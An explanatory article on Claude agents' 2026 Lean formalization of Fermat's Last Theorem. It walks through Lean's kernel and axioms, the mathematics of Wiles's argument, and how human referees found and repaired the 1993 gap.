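# Machine-Checked Verification and Human Refereeing in Claude's Formal Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

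## Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean and the September 2026 formalization

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when the exponent *n* is greater than 2. (For *n* = 2 there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5².) Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637, with a note that the margin was too narrow for the proof. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof more than 350 years later, in May 1995. Reviewers had found a gap in an earlier version, which Wiles took about a year to repair, with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

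On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean, a language in which a computer program can check every step of an argument. A team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof. Anthropic describes it as the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

### What a journal proof leaves out

Wiles's proof fills 129 pages of the *Annals of Mathematics*, in a 109-page paper by Wiles and a 20-page paper by Taylor and Wiles. It is that short because mathematicians skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. For example, an argument about Fermat's equation will often begin by saying that we may assume *a*, *b* and *c* have no common factor. This is because if *d* is their greatest common factor, we can write *a* = *da′*, *b* = *db′* and *c* = *dc′*. The equation becomes *d*ⁿ(*a′*ⁿ + *b′*ⁿ) = *d*ⁿ*c′*ⁿ, and cancelling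 *d*ⁿ leaves a solution with no common factor. Few papers would spell this out. In Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, it is a separate theorem with its own name and proof.

A journal proof can also cite earlier theorems in a few lines, and its readers can treat them as settled. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on results of Barry Mazur, Robert Langlands, Jerrold Tunnell and Kenneth Ribet, all published before Wiles announced his proof. Mazur's 1977 paper runs to 154 pages, more than the two 1995 papers together, and Langlands's contribution is a book.

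Formalization means rewriting a mathematical proof in a formal language so completely that a program can check every step. When an AI system does the rewriting, it is usually called autoformalization. A formal proof can use earlier theorems only if they also have formal proofs, all the way down to definitions and a few axioms. For the number theory behind Fermat's Last Theorem, much of this groundwork did not exist in 2026. Claude had to build modular curves, Hecke algebras, Galois representations and much else in Lean, and then prove the theorems of Mazur, Langlands, Tunnell and Ribet, at least in the special cases that the argument needs. This extra work is much of the reason 129 pages became 13 million lines.

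### Lean and its parts

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that immediately checks the definitions, statements and proofs a person or an AI agent writes in it. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), and the current version is Lean 4. Claude's proof builds on Mathlib, Lean's community-built library, which has nearly two million lines according to Lean's website. Michael Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* puts its contents at about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors. Sixty human reviewers examine contributions, and 28 of them, the maintainers, decide what to accept.

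Every object in Lean has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type ℕ, the natural numbers. A statement such as 1 + 1 = 2 is also a type, and its proofs are the objects, or terms, of that type (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). A program can therefore check a proof by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement.

People seldom write such expressions by hand. They write short commands called tactics, from which Lean builds a fully explicit proof term. For 1 + 1 = 2, the command `rfl` is enough, because both sides compute to the same number. Lean then passes the proof term to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each definition and proof term. According to the Lean reference manual, a faulty tactic does not endanger Lean's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

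An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare a new one, and a proof that relies on a false axiom doesn't establish its theorem. Lean therefore tracks the axioms each theorem depends on, and a one-line command lists them. Three axioms are standard and appear throughout Mathlib: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so a finished proof contains none. Authors often use it in unfinished work so that they can state a lemma and rely on it before proving it. Lean treats the placeholder as an appeal to a special axiom, `sorryAx`. The Lean guide to validating proofs explains that if a theorem depends, even indirectly, on a single `sorry`, `sorryAx` appears when the user prints that theorem's axioms.

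### The theorem's statement in Lean

Justin Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reproduces the final theorem of Claude's proof. Its statement is short enough to explain in full. The left column below contains the whole statement, read from top to bottom.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem fermat_last_theorem` | A theorem with this name follows. |
| `(n : ℕ)` | Let *n* be a natural number. The colon means "of type". |
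| `(hn : 3 ≤ n)` | Assume that *n* is at least 3. The label `hn` names the assumption so that the proof can refer to it. |
| `(a b c : ℕ)` | Let *a*, *b* and *c* be natural numbers. |
| `(ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)` | Assume that each of them is greater than zero. |
| `:` | The assumptions end here and the claim begins. |
| `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` | *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. |

A proof term for this statement works like a function. It takes a number *n*, a proof that *n* is at least 3, three more numbers, and proofs that each of those three is positive. It returns a proof that the two sides of the equation differ.

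The theorem needs the three assumptions about zero because ℕ includes 0 in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives a warning example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. His two-line definition looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but omits the positivity assumptions. Lean compiles it, even though the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

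The mistake in that example would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an author typed two assumptions that can never hold together, such as that *n* is at least 3 and also less than 3. The theorem would then be easy to prove, but proving it would establish nothing about Fermat's equation. Chen and colleagues note that the kernel certifies a proof of the statement as written, and that an AI-generated statement can be vacuous or miss a hypothesis and still be "proved". A person who knows the notation therefore has to read the statement, which takes only a minute or two for Fermat's Last Theorem.

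### The run of August 2026

Anthropic traces the idea of formalizing Wiles's proof to the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra, around 2005. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last entry without a formal proof on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems, a well-known benchmark for the field. Projects of this kind had been slow. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a formal check in Lean of work by the Fields medalist Peter Scholze, took volunteers and specialists about eighteen months. Buzzard has been leading a formalization of a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with five years of funding.

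Tianyi Peng works at Anthropic and also leads a group at Columbia University that develops software for formalizing mathematics with AI. Peng wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, though their code makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate. Moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and Shuze Chen built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, changed the outcome, according to DAPLab (2026), Peng and Chen's lab at Columbia.

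Prove2Me splits the work into cards. Each card holds one theorem statement and, once somebody has supplied it, the proof. An agent can prove a hard card by assuming several easier statements that still lack proofs. Those statements get their own cards, which other agents work on, and the cards form a tree with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top. The top card counts as proved only when every card below it is proved. Many agents can therefore work at once without editing one another's files, and no single agent has to hold the whole argument in memory.

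According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document to the announcement, the run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026 with dozens of agents. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. Two of the deepest parts of the argument stayed open until the end. At 10 p.m. US Eastern time on 17 August, an agent closed the last card, and the rest of the tree, including Fermat's Last Theorem, followed within seconds.

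The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, with about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the individual proof files. It is about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, but the line count overstates how much mathematics the proof contains. About 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate, and the agents often repeated work because they proved each card in isolation. Claude later estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of declarations elsewhere in the tree. The agents used a general-purpose internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which produced about six billion tokens of output.

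The proof uses Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. Anthropic's team confirmed both after the run by rebuilding everything outside the platform, and Buzzard compiled the code separately.

During the eleven-day run, humans supplied the one-line statement of the goal, but no other Lean and no mathematics. Their messages to the agents were mostly encouragement or remarks about priorities, such as Peng's "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." The proof also drew on earlier work. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files, with credit, from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization that covers a special class of exponents. The mathematical argument follows Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof.

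### One theorem and two kinds of check

Most published theorems have been checked only by human readers, but some of the newest results rely almost entirely on machine checking. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In November, Buzzard pointed out on Xena that nobody had yet done the basic tests for many of these, beginning with whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem has passed both human refereeing and machine checking, 31 years apart, with a good public record of each.

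Because the theorem's truth was not in doubt, it is also easier to examine what each method of checking did and what it took for granted. On the day of publication, Buzzard wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he was 99.9% sure the existing proof was correct, and that most number theorists were 100% sure. According to Buzzard, mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem itself from the formal version.

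The referees read Wiles's manuscript, whereas Lean's kernel checked a long formal proof that follows a later, simpler account of the argument and proves several famous theorems only in the cases it needs. The formal proof therefore certifies the theorem by much the same route, but not the 129 pages in the *Annals* line by line.

Several questions remain. What did the referees of 1993 to 1995 read, and what did they take on trust? How does the kernel check a proof term, and what would have to go wrong for it to accept a false theorem? A skeptic may also ask what the proof assumes by using the three axioms. Nobody has refereed the 13 million lines as mathematics, so confidence in them has to come from something other than reading. The definitions deep inside the proof, such as that of a modular elliptic curve, may not match what number theorists mean by the words, and it is unclear how much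 this matters when the final statement mentions none of them. And if almost everyone already believed the theorem, what did mathematicians gain from a formal proof of it, and which parts of refereeing do they still have to do?

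## The argument that was checked, from a counterexample to a contradiction

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem works by contradiction. Suppose that some *a*, *b* and *c* solve Fermat's equation. These numbers can be used to define an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation in two unknowns, with very odd properties. Wiles proved that a curve of this type must match a modular form, a highly symmetric function of a complex variable. Ribet had already proved that a second, much simpler modular form would then have to exist. No such form exists, so Fermat's equation has no solution.

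Claude's agents followed *Fermat's last theorem*, an exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. According to M. Ram Murty's MathSciNet review, it takes about 150 pages and uses a treatment of the commutative algebra by Gerd Faltings and Hendrik Lenstra. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) credits both with simplifications but leaves these simplifications out of the main text. For the opening steps, the agents used the blueprint of Buzzard's project, which later takes a more modern route.

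### From any exponent to a prime one

If *n* = *km*, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ is the same equation as (*a*ᵏ)ᵐ + (*b*ᵏ)ᵐ = (*c*ᵏ)ᵐ. For example, if *a*, *b* and *c* solve the equation with exponent 15, then their cubes solve it with exponent 5. Every whole number above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime, so it is enough to rule out solutions for those exponents. Fermat proved the case of 4. From here on, the exponent is an odd prime *p*, and *a*, *b* and *c* have no common factor.

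### The Frey curve

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation *y*² = *f*(*x*), where *f* is a cubic with three different roots, together with one extra point "at infinity". Its points can be added, as Colin McLarty explains in *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2024). The line through two points *P* and *Q* meets the curve at a third point, and *P* + *Q* is the reflection of that point in the *x*-axis. The point at infinity acts as zero.

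Exactly one of *a*, *b* and *c* is even. By swapping them and changing signs, one can arrange that *b* is even and that *a* leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The Frey curve is then

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ).

Yves Hellegouarch studied such curves in a 1972 thesis, according to Andrew Sutherland's 2022 MIT lecture *Fermat's Last Theorem*. Gerhard Frey suggested in the mid-1980s that the curves could not be modular.

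The roots of the cubic are 0, *a*ᵖ and −*b*ᵖ. The differences between them are *a*ᵖ, *b*ᵖ and *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ, which equals *c*ᵖ by Fermat's equation. The discriminant of the curve is 16 times the product of the squares of these differences, or 16(*abc*)²ᵖ. A change of variables removes a factor of 2¹² and gives the smallest discriminant the curve can have, 2⁻⁸(*abc*)²ᵖ.

The primes that divide this minimal discriminant are the curve's bad primes. Modulo an odd bad prime, two of the three roots become equal, but never all three, because *a* and *b* have no common factor. The choice of signs keeps the curve equally well behaved at 2. Mathematicians call such a curve semistable. The conductor of a semistable curve is the product of its bad primes, each taken once.

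If *a* = 3, *b* = 10 and *c* = 11 were a solution with exponent 17 (they are not), the Frey curve would have conductor *abc* = 330 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 11. Its minimal discriminant would be 2²⁶ · 3³⁴ · 5³⁴ · 11³⁴, a number with 84 digits. Sutherland's lecture explains why this looks suspicious. Lucien Szpiro conjectured that the discriminant can't be much larger than the sixth power of the conductor, and a Frey curve with a large exponent would violate that. Szpiro's conjecture remains unproved, so the proof instead uses the fact that the exponent 34 in the discriminant is a multiple of 17 and the exponent 26 is not.

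### Galois representations and Mazur's theorem

An elliptic curve has *p*² points *P* for which *p* copies of *P* add up to zero, counting the point at infinity. Their coordinates are usually irrational, but they are still algebraic numbers, meaning roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. The algebraic numbers have symmetries that preserve addition and multiplication, such as those that exchange √2 and −√2. Because the curve's equation has rational coefficients, each symmetry rearranges these points.

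All *p*² points are combinations of two of them, so a 2 × 2 matrix of whole numbers modulo *p* describes what each symmetry does. The rule that assigns each symmetry its matrix is the curve's mod *p* Galois representation. For the Frey curve and the prime 2, the points are (0, 0), (*a*ᵖ, 0), (−*b*ᵖ, 0) and the point at infinity. All four are rational, so every symmetry fixes them and its matrix is the identity. For larger primes the matrices are usually far more varied.

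The representation is reducible if some group of *p* points goes to itself under every symmetry, and irreducible otherwise. Ribet's theorem applies only to irreducible representations, and Barry Mazur's work implies that the Frey curve's representation is irreducible.

Anthropic describes the version that Claude's proof uses, which comes from Mazur's 1977 paper. If the representation were reducible, the Frey curve or a closely related curve would have a rational point of order *p*. That would give a rational point on a modular curve called X₀(*p*). The points of X₀(*p*) correspond to elliptic curves with a chosen subgroup of order *p*, except for two points called cusps. The new point would coincide with one cusp modulo 3 and with the other modulo another prime.

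Mazur showed that this can happen only if the difference between the two cusps is zero in the Jacobian of X₀(*p*), a group in which one can add and subtract points of the curve. But the order of this difference is the numerator of (*p* − 1)/12 in lowest terms. If the numerator is greater than 1, the difference isn't zero, which is a contradiction.

| *p* | (*p* − 1)/12 | Numerator | Does the argument work? |
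|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1 | No |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 | No |
| 11 | 5/6 | 5 | Yes |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 17 | 4/3 | 4 | Yes |

For every prime from 17 on, the fraction is greater than 1, so its numerator is too. Mazur's argument therefore covers 11 and all primes from 17 on, which is the range Anthropic gives. Buzzard wrote on Xena that the main proof works only for *p* ≥ 17. The two accounts differ only about 11, and this doesn't affect the proof because an older method covers 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

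### The small exponents

The older method goes back to Ernst Kummer in 1847. Let ζ be a complex number other than 1 whose *p*-th power is 1. Then *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ splits into *p* factors:

*a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + ζ*b*)(*a* + ζ²*b*) ⋯ (*a* + ζᵖ⁻¹*b*).

If the left side equals *c*ᵖ, the product on the right is a perfect *p*-th power. When ordinary whole numbers share no prime factor and their product is a *p*-th power, each of them is also a *p*-th power, up to sign. Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem along these lines in 1847. Joseph Liouville objected that Lamé had assumed unique factorization into primes for numbers involving ζ. Kummer showed that unique factorization fails for *p* = 23, as McLarty recounts.

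The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails. Kummer's argument works for every prime *p* that does not divide the class number for ζ. These primes are called regular. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67. *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes* (2023), a short paper on an early stage of the Lean work, states that about 60% of primes are expected to be regular, though nobody has proved that infinitely many are.

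*A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Best, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2025) finished the formal proof of Kummer's result. Mathlib already contained the proof for exponent 4. Together with the main argument for *p* ≥ 17, these results cover every exponent, with plenty of overlap.

Other presentations divide the work differently. Sutherland's lecture relies on Mazur's 1978 theorem about isogenies, which has exceptions at twelve primes, the largest of which is 163. The lecture treats these exponents separately, since Fermat's Last Theorem was known for them long before Wiles.

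### What it means for a curve to be modular

A modular form is a function *f*(*z*) of a complex number *z* with positive imaginary part. The forms that matter here have weight 2 and satisfy

*f*((*rz* + *s*)/(*tz* + *u*)) = (*tz* + *u*)² *f*(*z*)

for all whole numbers *r*, *s*, *t*, *u* with *ru* − *st* = 1 and *t* divisible by a fixed number *N*. The exponent 2 on the right is the weight, and *N* is the level. A low level is a strong demand, because the equation then has to hold for more choices of *t*. A cusp form is a modular form that vanishes at the cusps. It has an expansion *a*₁*q* + *a*₂*q*² + *a*₃*q*³ + ⋯, where *q* = e^(2π*iz*).

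An elliptic curve is modular if the coefficients of some weight 2 cusp form match the number of points on the curve modulo each prime, with finitely many exceptions. More precisely, if the curve has *M* points modulo the prime ℓ, the coefficient *a*ℓ should be ℓ + 1 − *M*. Take the curve *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*², which has conductor 11. Counting the point at infinity, it has 5 points modulo 2, 5 modulo 3 and 5 modulo 5. The formula gives −2, −1 and 1. There is a cusp form of weight 2 and level 11 that begins

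*q* − 2*q*² − *q*³ + 2*q*⁴ + *q*⁵ + ⋯

and its coefficients at 2, 3 and 5 are indeed −2, −1 and 1. The agreement continues for every other prime except 11.

The Galois representation determines the same counts, but only modulo *p*. For all but finitely many primes ℓ, there is a symmetry called Frobenius at ℓ whose matrix has trace (the sum of its two diagonal entries) equal to ℓ + 1 − *M* modulo *p*. A mod *p* representation is modular if these traces agree modulo *p* with the coefficients of a cusp form. This is a weaker condition than modularity of the curve, which requires the numbers to agree exactly.

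### Why the Frey curve would have to be modular

Wiles proved that every semistable elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. The Frey curve is semistable, so it would be modular. The proof begins with the prime 3, whatever the Fermat exponent is.

Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved a theorem which implies that an elliptic curve's mod 3 representation is modular if it is irreducible. Their method needs a solvable group of matrices, meaning one that can be built up in stages from commutative groups. The 48 invertible 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 form a solvable group, but the 480 invertible matrices modulo 5 do not. The underlying reason is also why there is a general formula in radicals for quartic equations but not for quintic equations.

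The Langlands–Tunnell theorem produces a form of weight 1, but Wiles needed one of weight 2. He multiplied the form by another of weight 1 whose expansion is 1 plus terms divisible by 3, so the product has weight 2 and the same coefficients modulo 3.

At this stage the curve's point counts match a modular form only modulo 3. The points of order 9, 27, 81 and so on determine the counts modulo higher powers of 3. Together they form the 3-adic representation, which determines the counts exactly. Wiles therefore had to prove that if the mod 3 representation is modular, so is the 3-adic one. This step, called modularity lifting, is by far the hardest part of the argument.

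A lift of the mod 3 representation is a representation with more precise matrices that reduce to the original ones modulo 3. Wiles compared two rings, which are systems in which one can add and multiply. The ring *R* describes all the lifts that satisfy certain conditions met by semistable elliptic curves. The ring *T* describes the lifts that come from modular forms. These are among the lifts that *R* describes, which gives a map from *R* onto *T*. If the map sends different elements of *R* to different elements of *T*, then *R* = *T* and every lift that satisfies the conditions comes from a modular form, including the one that belongs to the curve.

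In the spring of 1991 Wiles found that one can test for *R* = *T* by comparing two numerical invariants, one measuring congruences between modular forms and the other the number of lifts. Wiles calls this the turning point of the proof. The test reduced the problem to the lowest possible level. Taylor and Wiles settled that case in their joint paper, with an argument from September 1994 that replaced the flawed step in the 1993 version. They introduced auxiliary primes that leave remainder 1 on division by higher and higher powers of 3, and used them to combine the rings at different levels into a ring of power series, which is much easier to handle. The method also works for other odd primes.

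The remaining case is a semistable curve *E* whose mod 3 representation is reducible. For this case, Wiles used the prime 5. If the mod 5 representation were also reducible, *E* would have a rational subgroup of order 15 and would correspond to a rational point on the modular curve X₀(15). That curve has eight rational points. Four are cusps, and the other four correspond to curves whose conductors are divisible by 25. A semistable curve has a squarefree conductor, so *E* can't be one of them, and its mod 5 representation must be irreducible.

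There is no Langlands–Tunnell theorem for 5, so Wiles borrowed modularity from another curve. The elliptic curves that share the mod 5 representation of *E* form an infinite family, and Wiles showed that it contains a semistable curve *E′* whose mod 3 representation is irreducible. The steps then run as follows:

1. The mod 3 representation of *E′* is modular, by Langlands and Tunnell.
2. *E′* is modular, by modularity lifting at 3.
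3. The mod 5 representation of *E′* is therefore modular, and *E* has the same one.
4. *E* is modular, by modularity lifting at 5.

Wiles found this switch between 3 and 5 in May 1993, a month before announcing the proof. Claude's agents had proved it in Lean by the second day of their run.

### From level 330 to level 2

The modular form that matches the Frey curve has a level equal to the curve's conductor, which is 330 in the imaginary example. Many cusp forms exist at such levels, so the form's existence alone is not a contradiction.

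Ribet's theorem lowers the level. It applies to a modular elliptic curve whose mod *p* representation is irreducible, where *p* is again the Fermat exponent. The theorem removes from the level every prime that divides the conductor exactly once and whose exponent in the minimal discriminant is a multiple of *p*. At the lower level there is still a weight 2 cusp form whose coefficients agree with the curve's point counts modulo *p*, though they may no longer agree exactly.

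In the example, *p* is 17 and the minimal discriminant is 2²⁶ · 3³⁴ · 5³⁴ · 11³⁴. The primes 3, 5 and 11 drop out of the level because their exponent, 34, is a multiple of 17, while 2 stays because 26 is not. The level drops to 2 for every Frey curve, because each odd prime in (*abc*)²ᵖ has an exponent divisible by *p*, and the factor 2⁻⁸ shifts the exponent of 2 by 8, which is not a multiple of any odd prime.

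It remains to count the cusp forms of weight 2 and level 2. The number of independent cusp forms of weight 2 and level *N* equals the genus of the modular curve X₀(*N*), the number of holes in it when one views it as a surface. A standard formula gives the genus:

genus = 1 + μ/12 − ν₂/4 − ν₃/3 − ν∞/2.

For a prime level *N*, the four quantities are easy to find.

| Quantity | How to find it | *N* = 2 | *N* = 11 |
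|---|---|---|---|
| μ | *N* + 1 | 3 | 12 |
| ν₂ | Solutions of *x*² + 1 = 0 modulo *N* | 1 | 0 |
| ν₃ | Solutions of *x*² + *x* + 1 = 0 modulo *N* | 0 | 0 |
| ν∞ | Number of cusps | 2 | 2 |

At level 11 the genus is 1 + 12/12 − 0 − 0 − 2/2 = 1, which is why there is a form to match the curve in the earlier example. At level 2 it is

1 + 3/12 − 1/4 − 0 − 2/2 = 0.

The only cusp form of weight 2 and level 2 is therefore the zero function. The form from Ribet's theorem begins with *q*, so it isn't zero. This contradiction means that no such numbers *a*, *b* and *c* exist.

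### What Wiles proved and what he cited

Wiles's paper contains only part of this chain. Its main result is that semistable elliptic curves are modular, and it derives Fermat's Last Theorem from that in one paragraph of the introduction.

| Step | Who proved it | In the 1995 papers |
|---|---|---|
| The Frey curve's mod *p* representation is irreducible | Mazur, 1977–78 | Taken for granted, as part of Ribet's result |
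| Irreducible mod 3 representations are modular | Langlands, 1980, and Tunnell, 1981 | Cited; Wiles adds the step from weight 1 to weight 2 |
| Modularity lifting | Wiles, and Taylor and Wiles | Proved |
| The switch between 3 and 5 | Wiles | Proved, with the points of X₀(15) taken from published tables |
| Matching point counts give a map from a modular curve to the elliptic curve | Serre and Faltings | Cited |
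| Level lowering | Ribet, 1986, published 1990 | Cited |
| No nonzero cusp forms of weight 2 and level 2 | Classical | Stated as a simple check |

The fifth row comes from a difference in definitions. Wiles calls a curve modular if a modular curve X₀(*N*) covers it. Getting from matching point counts to such a covering requires a theorem that Serre had proved for the semistable case and Faltings had proved in general.

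Claude's agents could not cite any of these theorems. According to Anthropic, they finished their case of Mazur's theorem on the fifth day and Langlands–Tunnell on the morning of the eleventh. Only level lowering, which Wiles could cite, and modularity lifting, which he had to prove, stayed open until the last minute of the run.

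## How human referees checked Wiles's proof, 1993 to 1995

The first version of Wiles's proof failed at modularity lifting, the hardest step of the argument. A referee's question exposed the gap in August 1993, two months after Wiles had announced the proof. The same referee had attended an entire lecture course on that step in the spring and noticed nothing wrong.

### What a referee does

A mathematician who wants to publish a proof sends the manuscript to a journal. An editor decides whether the result is important enough, often after asking senior mathematicians for a quick opinion, and then looks for a referee to check it. The referee usually works alone. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) explains that editors seldom ask for a second technical report because the first one takes so much work. The referee normally knows who the author is but remains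 anonymous to the author.

The referee writes a report that lists unclear or doubtful steps and recommends for or against publication. The author answers, sometimes over several rounds, and the editor decides. Readers of the published paper learn only that the journal accepted it, not how closely the referee checked the proofs.

Journal proofs skip steps, so much of a referee's work is judging what is missing. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) draws on Don Fallis's distinction between steps the author worked out but omitted for brevity and steps the author never worked out. The two look the same on the page, so a referee who can't follow a step has to ask. Usually the author can supply the details. Occasionally the referee remains unconvinced but can't find a definite error, and then neither side can settle the matter.

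### Six referees and 200 pages

Wiles arranged a private check before submitting anything. In January 1993 he told Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, that he expected to prove enough of the modularity conjecture to settle Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles then presented the delicate part as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves", as both men told PBS for a 1997 documentary. The students did not know what the calculations were for, and within a few weeks Katz was the only one left in the audience. The lectures revealed no errors.

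Wiles announced the proof in three lectures in Cambridge, England, on 21–23 June 1993. Few people could have checked it during the lectures. Buzzard, then a second-year graduate student, recalls on Xena that the first lecture was "completely incomprehensible" and that he skipped the other two.

The manuscript, about 200 pages long, went to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the editor divided it among six reviewers. A video transcript on Coconote names the editor as Barry Mazur, whose theorem the proof relies on. Splitting up the manuscript let each referee study one part in depth, but it also meant that the full proof did not get six independent readings.

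Katz received the part he had heard in the spring and went through it with Luc Illusie, a French mathematician. Katz told PBS that he did nothing else in July and August. He read line by line and e-mailed Wiles once or twice a day with questions about anything that seemed wrong or that he didn't understand. Wiles could answer nearly all of them. Late in August Wiles faxed an answer that Katz found unsatisfactory, and a second fax did not help. By the end of September Wiles knew that the argument had a serious problem.

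According to Singh (1997), in *The extraordinary story of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles said the error was so subtle that he had missed it completely, and that even a mathematician would need two or three months with that part of the manuscript to understand it. The lecture course may have failed to catch such a subtle error because listeners had to keep up with the speaker, whereas a referee can stop at one line and refuse to go on.

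Katz was hardly an independent judge, since he worked down the hall from Wiles and had known about the project for months. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed want independent opinions on whether a result is important, but some accept a technical referee who is close to the author, because they regard correctness as objective.

Nobody outside this small group could look for the error, because Wiles did not release the manuscript. Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg wrote *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* partly to make up for this. In early December 1993, shortly before their report went to press, Wiles announced that the calculation of a "precise upper bound for the Selmer group" was not yet complete.

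### The missing bound

Wiles's test for *R* = *T*, which means that every suitable lift comes from a modular form, compares two numbers. In the simplest case, which Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, sets out, it begins with an inequality:

number of elements in *S* ≥ 3ᵏ.

Here *S* is a finite group called a Selmer group, which measures how much room there is for lifts close to a known modular one. On the right, 3ᵏ is the highest power of 3 that divides a number η ("eta"), which measures congruences between modular forms. If the two sides are equal, then *R* = *T*. The inequality always holds, so Wiles only had to prove that *S* has at most 3ᵏ elements.

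In 1991 Wiles learned of a new method by Matthias Flach. It shows that η times any element of *S* is zero, but it doesn't limit how many elements there are. Suppose η = 9, so that *S* should have exactly 9 elements. The whole numbers modulo 9 form a group with 9 elements, and pairs of whole numbers modulo 9 form a group with 81. Flach's result is consistent with *S* being either group, because 9 times any element is zero in both.

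Wiles tried to get from one kind of limit to the other by extending Flach's construction to an Euler system, a device invented by Victor Kolyvagin that has several levels of linked objects. The first level gives information like Flach's, and the higher levels restrict the size of the whole group. By the fall of 1992 Wiles believed he had built the higher levels. The questions from Katz and Illusie led him to discover that he had not, and nobody managed to build them afterwards.

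The rest of the proof remained valid. Rubin and Silverberg identify results from the Cambridge lectures that did not depend on the missing calculation, including the first proof that infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves are modular. Fermat's Last Theorem did depend on it, so it remained unproved. The Independent quoted the number theorist André Weil, who compared proving the theorem to climbing Everest and said that a climber who stops 100 yards below the summit has not climbed it.

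### A way around the gap

Richard Taylor, whom Singh describes as one of the referees, joined Wiles in January 1994 to help repair the proof. When they could not save the Euler system, they tried a different argument based on the prime 2, which reached a dead end in late August. Taylor still thought the Euler system might be salvageable. Wiles took a last look at it, mainly to work out exactly why it failed, and on 19 September he saw how to complete an approach he had abandoned in 1991.

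Other mathematicians had already supplied some of what he needed. At the Cambridge conference, Ehud de Shalit had told Wiles about a result on primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by *p*. In February 1994 Darmon encouraged Wiles to explain part of the older approach. While lecturing on it at Princeton, Wiles switched to auxiliary primes of this kind almost without noticing.

Faltings points out that the new argument does not close the gap but goes around it. Taylor and Wiles begin with the minimal case, in which every prime where the curve behaves badly already shows up in the mod 3 representation. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

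1. Let *r* be the number of generators that the ring *R* needs. For each *n*, choose *r* auxiliary primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 3ⁿ.
2. Relax the conditions at these primes. This gives larger rings *R*₁ and *T*₁, and the primes can be chosen so that *R*₁ still needs only *r* generators.
3. A group with 3ⁿʳ elements acts freely on *T*₁, which forces *T*₁ to be large. Since *R*₁ maps onto *T*₁, it must be large too, and there can be few relations among its generators.
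4. As *n* grows, these relations disappear. In the limit, *R*₁ and *T*₁ are the same ring of power series.
5. Imposing the same *r* extra relations on both rings turns them back into *R* and *T*, so *R* = *T*.

The bound on *S* now follows without an Euler system. The proof extends to the general case by adding the remaining bad primes and tracking both sides of the inequality. Wiles had an upper limit on how much the left side can grow, and work by Ribet and Yasutaka Ihara gives a lower limit for the right side. The two limits agree, so the sides remain equal.

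### Publication and the literature behind it

Wiles and Taylor spent a few days checking the details. On 25 October 1994 they released two manuscripts. Rubin (1994), in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem*, told other mathematicians that the long one relied on the short one for a crucial step. Unlike in 1993, any specialist could now read the whole argument. In the published paper Wiles thanks Diamond for help with the final version, and Brian Conrad, de Shalit, Faltings, Ribet, Rubin, Christopher Skinner and Taylor for comments. Faltings also found a simplification, which appears in an appendix to the joint paper.

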